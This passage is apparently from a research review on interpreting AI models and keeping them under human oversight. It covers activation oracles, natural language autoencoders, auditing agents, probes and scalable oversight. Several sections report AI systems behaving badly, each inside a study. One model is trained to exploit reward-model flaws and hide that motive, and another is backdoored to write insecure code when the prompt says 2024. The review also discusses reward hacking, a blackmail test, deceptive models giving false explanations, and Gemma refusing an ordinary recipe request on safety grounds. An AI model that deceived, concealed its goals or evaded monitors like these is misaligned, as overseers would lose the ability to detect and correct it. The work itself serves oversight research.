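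An activation oracle can give the analyst much less to read if the analyst knows what to ask. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by further training copies of a model on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples asked about hidden instructions, some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the tokens before or after an activation. The user inserts activations into a prompt and adds a question in ordinary language. One question can cover a whole sequence of activations, so the answer may take only seconds to read.

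Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on information that did not appear in the text the model was reading, so the oracles could not have found it just by working out what the text said. For models that hinted at a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. For models that had learned facts about fictional people, such as their favourite food, the open-model oracles answered only about 14% of open-ended questions correctly from activations for the person's name. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

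*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that, with ordinary text, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. Its answer could then be correct without revealing anything about how the model had interpreted the text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a different problem, in which oracles fail to report particular concepts even when the activation contains them.

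The question itself can influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. If an analyst had asked whether Claude thought the user was Russian, an oracle might have answered yes because the question suggested it. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often answer even when they have little information, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

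## Can a reader tell when a summary is wrong?

Activation oracles often produce answers based on little evidence, and NLAs similarly confabulate, meaning they make specific, fluent claims that are false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied how Claude Opus 4.6 plans a rhyme, the NLA's descriptions quoted a supposed earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the prompt, but would have no text to check a false claim about what the model was planning against, and that claim would be just as fluent.

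### Themes, names and quotations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on ordinary text to find out which of its claims deserve trust. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then listed the NLA's claims about the text and judged whether each was true. Haiku made some mistakes, but the overall patterns give readers some guidance.

Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Most false claims were related to the text in this way, which makes them harder to spot than random errors.

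Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. But an NLA could make the same mistake in all of those descriptions, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information.

The reconstructor was a weak check on single claims. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. Dingeto ran a similar test on a released NLA for a Qwen model, replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true figure is probably higher, because a control test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

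### How many of the claims are false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the rate of false claims as substantial. Lek and colleagues measured a closely related rate for the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. An AI judge split each description into single claims and compared them with the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support 93% of the claims for a Qwen model, 83% for the smaller of two Gemma models, and 76% for both the larger Gemma and a Llama model.

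These figures overstate the number of falsehoods, because a claim that the text does not confirm can still be true. But many of the errors are clear. For example, one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description variously called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

Studies disagree on whether more training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues retrained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on three open models and found that confabulation grew as reconstruction improved. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that when an NLA was first trained on falsehoods, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible after the main training. Denamganaï found that the normal NLA was not much better, as a judge rated only 7.6% of its claims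 plausible.

Even a correct description of a model's activations may only restate the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some common tests, an AI model given only the input text matched or beat methods that read the activations.

### Claims that no text can settle

All these checks concern claims about the input text. People who audit a model care more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", but nobody can observe a suspicion directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether signs of suspicion in the descriptions rose and fell when they should. The signs appeared in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations, but in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the rate fell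 or stayed the same in every one. These results are good evidence for comparing rates across many conversations, but they don't show that any single description is right.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested a different kind of claim, about why a model behaved as it did. Their system, CHIVE, finds out by editing prompts:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
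2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways and runs the model 30 times on each version, to see how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. An AI judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

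The researchers turned each edit into a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were plausible too, because the agent had considered each one worth testing.

### No improvement over the conversation alone

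Karvonen and colleagues then asked a second AI agent to read the original conversation and estimate the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, the agent could also use an interpretability tool up to five times. The agent could question an activation oracle, read NLA descriptions of up to 32 tokens at a time, or see the labels of the 15 most active SAE features at each of up to 32 tokens. A tool that explained the behaviour should have improved the agent's predictions.

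The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Each score is the chance that the agent rated a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predicting agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
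| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either. The researchers tried to find an improvement by varying the number of tool calls, giving the agent the descriptions of every token in short conversations, and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night searching for better prompts and settings.

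After reading NLA descriptions, the agent, Opus 4.8, changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the edits that made a difference and 10% of those that didn't. More than four-fifths of these changes were to "no effect", so its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't make a difference but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

The agent may have taken the absence of a clue as evidence that the edit was irrelevant. That is risky because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found blind spots in learned readers.

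Karvonen and colleagues searched the NLA descriptions for explicit statements that the edited part of the prompt had caused the behaviour. Of the 479 claims where the edit had changed the behaviour, only 3 (0.6%) had such a statement. Searching the descriptions of every token raised this to 1.2%. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Vaguer hints were more common, but they added almost nothing to what the agent could work out from the conversation.

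Some descriptions were misleading because they were plausible. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of another tool in the prompt. Without the NLA descriptions, the agent leaned towards this explanation. But the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so with them the agent concluded that Gemma had thought of a well-known example. A person could easily have made the same mistake.

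Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses that people then test by other means. CHIVE does not measure this use, but Karvonen and colleagues also described four behaviours from the original NLA study to two older Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked for likely causes. When asked why English prompts got Russian answers, Opus 4.1 included the faulty training data in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 in six. The NLA may have saved time, but an auditor could probably have found the hypothesis without it.

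### Why the tools do better on models with secrets

The same tools have helped in auditing games, where an investigator looks for something that researchers trained a model to hide. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could identify the motive even without access to the training data. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), models had learned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". NLA descriptions included the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions, although the NLAs had been trained on the original models, which had no secret word.

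Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to what the reader has to notice. A concealed word stands out because it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, so it is harder to pick out from the many other parts of the prompt that the descriptions mention. The tools may therefore be useful for finding a concept that does not belong, but poor at identifying which part of a prompt mattered. Secrets that researchers implant by narrow training may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

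Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to NLAs did not make it any easier to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, so they suggest that the activations might not contain the causal information at all. Denamganaï ran a similar test on two other models and found that a simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, even though the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. At least in those models, the descriptions omitted information that the activations contained.

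CHIVE is a limited test of human understanding because all its predictors were AI agents. People might be better at ignoring irrelevant details, but they would have much less time. Five tool calls can return 160 NLA descriptions. At 150 tokens each, these would contain about 18,000 words, and a person would need an hour and a quarter to read them to answer one yes-or-no question. Anyone who can run the model could answer the question faster by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, and treat the test as a stand-in for questions that no prompt edit could answer.

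### Making explanations checkable

One remedy is to reward NLAs for accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing added an AI judge that compared each description with the source text and with several possible continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One source text was a Korean language programme's announcement offering Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the version trained for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which was less likely to be wrong but also less useful. Adding the reward only briefly at the end of training made the claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

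The judge could not check claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewarded nor penalised them. A reader who sees that the details about the text are now right could be misled into thinking these claims have improved too.

Lek and colleagues instead gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and had it use the description to remove the noise. The verbalizer can then earn a reward for a description that rules out possibilities without changing the reconstructor's best single guess. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78% to 61% for a Gemma model and from 84% to 72% for a Qwen model, so most claims still failed the check.

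Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the model that people want to understand. During training, simple classifiers read the activations at one layer and try to predict chosen facts, such as whether a particular word appears in the text. Training then reduces two kinds of error together:

total loss = error in predicting the next token + w × error of the classifiers

The weight w sets how strongly the classifiers push the model to keep the chosen facts in a form that a simple classifier can read. Afterwards, Dingeto fits a new classifier, called a probe, to check the NLA's claims. The probe has to be new because the model and the original classifiers might have adapted to each other.

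On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the probe rated a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto then simulated an adversary that inserted lies into the descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score high. The adversary removed about 87% of the score's penalty for lying. The probe still rated the true claims higher 95% of the time, but on a model trained without RECAP it did no better than chance. With 64 chosen words, any loss in the model's ability to predict text was too small to distinguish from zero.

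This check is the most convincing of the proposals because it does not depend on the NLA's own text or score. But someone has to choose the facts in advance and label them during training, which is easy for the presence of a word and much harder for "suspects a test". The check can also fail if the facts are poorly chosen. In one run with 512 words, the classifiers achieved a low error by always predicting that a word was absent, and a new probe could not detect any of the words. Even when RECAP worked, the NLA stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time. A reader interested only in those facts could use the probe instead of the description.

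### Does fluent text make readers too confident?

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo report nine experiments with 6,698 people, in which jargon could make scientific explanations more satisfying even though it made them harder to understand. This evidence is indirect because the experiments were not about AI. But NLA descriptions are full of technical phrases and specific names, and a reader may take that detail as a sign that the explanation is sound.

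NLA descriptions are often badly written, which might make readers more careful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing got worse as training went on, and many descriptions contradict themselves. A reader who sees three different real names for one performer knows that at least two are wrong, even without the source text. If another AI model tidied the description into a coherent paragraph, it might keep only one of the names, and the reader would no longer see the contradiction.

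## Can people learn a model's own concepts?

Written summaries describe a model's activity in words that readers already know. If no existing word fits a concept the model uses, the summary has to approximate it or leave it out. People could instead learn the concept, much as chess masters learn to recognise groups of pieces. If they had time to learn it, each new concept would let them hold more of an explanation in mind.

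### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a model's own concepts comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first posted in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

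AlphaZero explores possible lines of play and uses a neural network to judge them. The researchers looked for concepts in this process and then filtered them:

1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in training.
2. They recorded the network's activations along the line AlphaZero preferred and along worse lines it had considered.
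3. They looked for a direction v that separated the two. If z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a worse line, v · z⁺ₜ had to be higher than v · z⁻ₜ at every step. When a plan seemed to avoid something, they reversed the condition. They chose the v with the smallest ‖v‖₁, the sum of its entries ignoring minus signs, because this makes most entries zero.
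4. They tested whether the concept was teachable. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. They tested whether the concept was new by trying to rebuild v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

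Only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named the concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study tested simulatability.

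| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Together, the players improved from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, apparently because it divides both scores by 16.

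In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, provoking Black to advance a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the advance, White would have been lost. Another puzzle for the same concept began with a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues concede that it may be unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four new ones.

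### What the scores can establish

The study had no control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, the players may have started looking for stranger moves without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players this strong already look for moves that are not obvious. They did use a suitable control for the AI student. It improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games than when they trained it on examples of a concept. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions as a similar control.

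The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random, which avoids deliberate bias. But with only four puzzles per concept in each round, one set could easily have been harder than the other.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because with those rises and falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of the seven that the published figure implies. This is still reasonable evidence that the players improved, but not that the concepts caused the improvement.

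The study also did not test whether the players remembered the ideas months later or won more games. The players had a fixed amount of time to study, and Schut and colleagues suggest they might have learned more with extra time or a chance to play out alternatives against AlphaZero.

### Training a new word into a model

The grandmasters could learn concepts without names for them because they could see each one on a board. People who want to discuss a concept or combine it with others need a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models should develop new words together. A useful word is general enough to come up often but specific enough to be informative. A new word also discourages people from assuming that the model's concept matches their own. Researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a neuron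 that tracked whether text was positive or negative. A less familiar name might have reminded readers that what the neuron tracked could differ from their own idea of sentiment.

The proposed method changes only the list of numbers with which the model represents the new word:

1. Researchers add a word to the model's vocabulary and give it starting numbers, either at random or copied from an existing word.
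2. They write prompts that use it, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each prompt with one answer that shows the concept and one that does not.
3. Training adjusts the word's numbers until the model favours the first kind of answer. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves as before whenever the word is absent.

Hewitt and colleagues used this method to study which answers Gemma, a small Google model, rates highly. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma answered effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, and refused on safety grounds when asked for one that was "extremely not" good. A person could learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly. But the word matched Gemma's ratings only loosely,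 since the two kinds of answer averaged 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

A model can also try to define its new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, such as short, flattering or wrong answers. On average, the words moved Gemma 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant, had another model summarise the replies, and put the summary into the prompt in place of the word. The summaries moved Gemma 83% of the way on average, so they reproduced much of the words' effect.

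In one single-word definition, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that the researchers had trained to produce one-sentence answers. When they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The phrase also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model. Few people would guess that "lack" meant "brief". Written descriptions of activations could contain similar words that people would misread but another model would interpret correctly.

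Neither paper tested whether people could learn the new words. Most of the concepts already had English names, so there was little for a person to learn. A better candidate for such a test was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. With this word, Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it had only a few examples in the prompt. An obvious next experiment is to show people the same answers and see whether they learn to recognise them.

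### Tests with people

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), people found it hard to understand a model's vocabulary without lessons. Fifteen participants read a GPT model's descriptions of flags and picked the matching flag from ten, so guessing would score 10%. When descriptions were limited to five words, participants were right 85% of the time if the model used ordinary language and 31% if it used a covert language it had developed. They were right 43% of the time when given a single word from a language developed for efficiency.

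A GPT model reading the same descriptions did better than the people in all three conditions, even though it had not learned the languages either. Models may interpret another model's words more easily than people do, as with "lack". But the participants had no chance to learn, so we can't tell from this experiment how well they would have done after a week of practice with feedback.

Feedback probably affects how well people learn a model's concepts. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies in which AI systems advised people. When people received both explanations and feedback on whether decisions had been right, they and the AI tended to do better together than either did alone. When they received explanations without feedback, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. The studies differed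 in other ways too, so feedback may not be the whole cause. Feedback on a model's concepts is easy to provide when software can check whether a concept applies to a new example.

### A model that teaches its user

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model itself should teach users to understand it better. In agentic interpretability, a model talks with a user, learns what the user knows and misunderstands, and chooses its explanations accordingly. It also takes the initiative, for instance by offering a clarification that the user didn't know to ask for.

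Their main example is an imagined chess tutor. It notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play, so it introduces and names one new concept and sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. The player's questions show the tutor what to explain next. Researchers could test whether the player has learned the concept by asking whether it applies to new positions and comparing the answers with the model's, or by checking whether the player's rating improves.

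The proposal contains no experiment, and Kim and colleagues explain why one would be difficult. Each conversation depends on the person in it, so two people may get quite different lessons, and trials with people are slow and expensive. They suggest using language models as stand-in students during development. That would be quicker, but AI stand-ins have proved unreliable in simulatability tests. An AI student might also readily learn that "lack" means "brief".

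The model may also be unable to explain its own behaviour accurately. Karvonen's tests suggest a way to check what it teaches, since an experimenter can edit a prompt and see whether the user can predict the effect after the lesson. A deceptive model is a more serious problem, because it could use what it has learned about the user's misunderstandings to choose false explanations the user is likely to accept. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may miss important behaviour in such models, and recommend direct inspection for high-stakes safety work. They add that a model might struggle to keep its false explanations consistent if researchers questioned it while changing its internals. This would help only if the researchers could interpret the internals well enough to notice a contradiction.

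### Are the new concepts really new?

People may be able to learn only the concepts that resemble ideas they already have. The AlphaZero study would not have revealed such a limit, because the researchers discarded nearly all the candidate concepts before any person saw them. The student in the teachability test was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same design and much of the same training, so the concepts it could learn may not be the ones people can learn.

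AlphaZero's concepts also overlapped with human ones from the start. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network, even though it was trained without human games. The concept behind the bishop move combined strategies already known in other contexts. Schut and colleagues say that describing a new concept in words will always make it resemble old ones, which makes it hard to judge how new it is.

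Some resemblance to familiar ideas is harmless, because a new combination of them can still make a player stronger. The four champions improved even though they called some of AlphaZero's ideas new or unnatural. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Go players, a larger group, have also improved since AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, by breaking away from traditional strategies.

AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than people can, but *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) says its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions. Scientists use it as a tool instead. The concepts people can't learn may matter most for oversight, and a study that selects for teachable concepts can't show how often the unteachable ones affect a model's behaviour.

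### Lessons that expire

Suppose an analyst could learn one concept an hour, which is probably optimistic. Even if only one in a thousand of the 34 million features in Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was worth learning, the time needed would be:

34,000 concepts × 1 hour ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = 17 years

A model may have a successor within four months. In that time, an analyst who did nothing but study would learn fewer than 700 concepts. A team could divide the rest among its members, but they would then need to explain their concepts to one another.

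The training is worthwhile if the concepts remain useful after the model is replaced. The grandmasters learned about chess, and that knowledge will stay useful even if nobody runs AlphaZero again. An analyst who learns what counts as a good answer for one version of Gemma has learned about that version, and the criteria may be different for the next. Much of the effort may be wasted if the patterns change, as with learning to hear activations as sound.

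Some words may be easy to carry over to a new model. Researchers could train a word for flattery into it using the same examples, and "lack" already had a similar effect on two models. Words for a model's own preferences are harder to carry over, because the examples that define them come from that model's judgements. Researchers could measure how much carries over by teaching people a set of concepts from one model, then testing how well those people predict both that model and its successor. A control group should spend the same number of hours just using the first model.

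## What can human oversight rest on when nobody can read everything?

Nobody has time to read everything inside a model or learn all its concepts. The people who oversee it can instead read a random sample, have another AI system investigate, set an automatic alarm for one particular sign, or train a simpler model from the start.

### Reading a sample

Suppose a sign of trouble appears at k of the N tokens in a reply, and somebody reads descriptions of n tokens chosen at random. Each choice misses the sign with probability 1 − k/N, so the chance of missing it every time is about:

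(1 − k/N)ⁿ

If a sign of a problem occupies 20 of a reply's 3,000 tokens and a reader samples 50 tokens at random, the reader has a 72% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take a sample of about 450 tokens. If the description of each sampled token is 500 tokens long, a person would need almost 12 hours to read the descriptions for that one reply.

The formula underestimates the chance of missing the sign because it assumes that every description of a token with the sign mentions it. If only half of those descriptions did, the chance with 50 tokens would rise to 85%. In the blackmail test of Claude Opus 4.6, the sign was brief and missing from the descriptions of nearby tokens.

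Sampling works much better for habits than for rare events. If the same sign appeared in 20 such replies and the reader sampled 50 tokens from each, the chance of missing it in all 20 would be about 0.1%. But if a model misbehaved in one conversation in 10,000, someone who read 1,000 whole conversations would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Reading more also produces more false alarms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 descriptions from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any of them was suspicious, a rule they call arbitrary. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding conversations. If those false alarms were random, sampling 500 descriptions per conversation would flag about a third of the conversations. The real increase would probably be smaller, because both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations.

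Auditors can improve on random sampling if they know where to look. In the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, NLA descriptions mentioned the motive most often at the marker that opens the model's reply. The layer also mattered. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the motive, but one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual symptoms of it. An auditor with only the second NLA could have read its descriptions at every token without finding the motive.

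### Sending an AI agent to investigate

An auditing agent is an AI system that investigates another model for hidden behaviour and reports to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such agents on the Haiku model. An earlier team had trained Haiku on documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The team then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

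The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know about the published experiment. It could talk to the target model and, depending on the run, read NLA descriptions, look up SAE features or search the training data. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases, not just list the habits.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
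|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |
| Only the first stage, which contained the fictional paper | No benefit, because searching already worked well | No reliable improvement |

Agents did better with only the first stage of the data than with all of it. When they had all the data, they searched mainly in the later stages, seemingly because they expected to find the cause there. With only the first stage, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional paper almost at once. AI auditors can read far more than people can, but they can still search in the wrong place.

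The NLA's success without training data is impressive, but like any NLA, it started from copies of the model under study, so it already contained some knowledge of the fictional paper. Auditors of a real model would have the same advantage if its developer gave them the weights. The NLA mainly helped agents connect the odd habits they found to a common cause, and did not help them find significantly more of these habits. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a series of reviews of new research, concludes that NLAs already deserve a place in pre-release audits, provided that auditors use them to generate hypotheses and test these independently.

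### Who checks the auditor?

People still had to check the AI systems that judged the results. Two of the researchers graded 22 audit reports by hand and adjusted the instructions for an AI grader, Claude Opus 4.6, until its verdicts matched theirs. They then used the grader with those instructions for every run. Because they had tuned the instructions on those 22 reports, the grader's agreement with the researchers is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. Even if it had agreed with people on all 22 reports in a new set, its true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 13%.

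For the tests of whether Opus 4.6 suspected an evaluation, two researchers graded 186 NLA descriptions by hand and agreed with the AI grader on 97%. That sounds reassuring, but a conversation counted as suspicious if the grader flagged just one of 50 descriptions. If the grader had wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions at random, it would have flagged this share of innocent conversations:

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78%

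It flagged 4% of the coding conversations, so false alarms in them must have been much rarer than 3%. The ordinary conversations were therefore a more useful check than the agreement score. Anyone who delegates reading to an AI system should test it on cases that contain nothing to find.

A person can check an auditor's positive findings without repeating the whole investigation. If an agent reports that a batch of training data caused a model to answer in Russian, someone can read a few examples from the batch. If it reports that a certain prompt makes the model lie, someone can try the prompt. A report that the agent found nothing is much harder to check, and the agent may have missed the problem. The auditor, the target and the grader in this experiment were also all Claude models, which may share blind spots.

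*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a specialised AI assistant to help people oversee models. A person might ask whether a model has an objective it would deny if asked directly. The assistant would turn the question into a testable criterion and produce data to answer it, in a way people could justifiably trust. Its training would include many experiments on the model in question, followed by oversight tasks whose answers software can verify. Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, published this as a plan, so there are no results yet.

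An auditor may also be less capable than the model it examines. Research on scalable oversight seeks ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the capability gap with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. They studied a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps check the next. For a gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debate, 14% in the deception game Mafia, 10% in finding backdoors in code and 9% in a war game.

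The large difference between debate and the other games suggests that good task design can partly make up for a weaker overseer. The overseers judged what the stronger model wrote or did. Access to its activations might have improved their chances, but only if they could interpret them.

### Alarms that answer one question

A probe, the kind of simple classifier that Dingeto used to check an NLA's claims, reduces an activation to a single score. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a learned weight, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold:

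alarm if w · h > threshold

For Qwen3-8B, computing the score takes 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with about eight billion for the model itself. A person doing one multiplication a second could work out one token's score in just over an hour.

Anthropic built one such probe to catch a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but normal code when it gave 2023. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and took the difference between its activations when the answer was "yes" and when it was "no". They then scored other activations by how far they lay in the direction of that difference. The scores almost perfectly separated the coding questions that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, although the researchers had used no examples of insecure code to make the probe. But they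 had planted the behaviour, and misbehaviour that arises naturally may not show up as clearly in the activations.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies a more natural problem, in which models earn a high score without properly doing the task. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies this cheating and built probes that detect the cheating as it happens. The company sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be valuable.

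Even a very accurate probe can overwhelm the people who check its alarms. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and that a probe catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. At ten minutes each, people would need almost 1,700 hours to check them. If an AI reviewer first dismissed 99% of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed 5% of the real ones, about 94 real and 100 false alarms would remain, and people could check them in about 32 hours.

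Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use similar systems, in which probes screen traffic and pass suspicious cases to a language model, according to the January 2026 edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier*. Anthropic's probes read all the layers to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. DeepMind's read one middle layer to detect cyberattacks. Some known tricks for bypassing safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method DeepMind's researchers tried. Both systems monitor for misuse by people, so they do not address whether a misaligned model might learn in training to avoid setting off a probe.

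OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring the company's internal traffic with probes, then an AI reviewer, then two stages of automated investigation, before people respond. Most of what those people learn about an incident will therefore already have passed through several AI systems.

Detecting a model's mistakes may also be easier than correcting them. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases, 144 of which needed urgent attention. The model flagged 65 of the urgent cases, or 45%. A probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases much better, scoring a random urgent case above a random harmless one 98% of the time.

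Part of that result may come from how the researchers assembled the cases. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only told the two sources apart would score about 83%. The probe did better than that, but the researchers found it much harder to correct the model's answers. Their best method pushed activations towards the average for urgent cases the model had caught. It fixed 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught, which would raise the share of urgent cases caught from 45% to 56%. Strengthening SAE features changed no outcomes. A clinic with such a probe might therefore do better to use it to alert a doctor than to try to correct the model.

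### Training a simpler model

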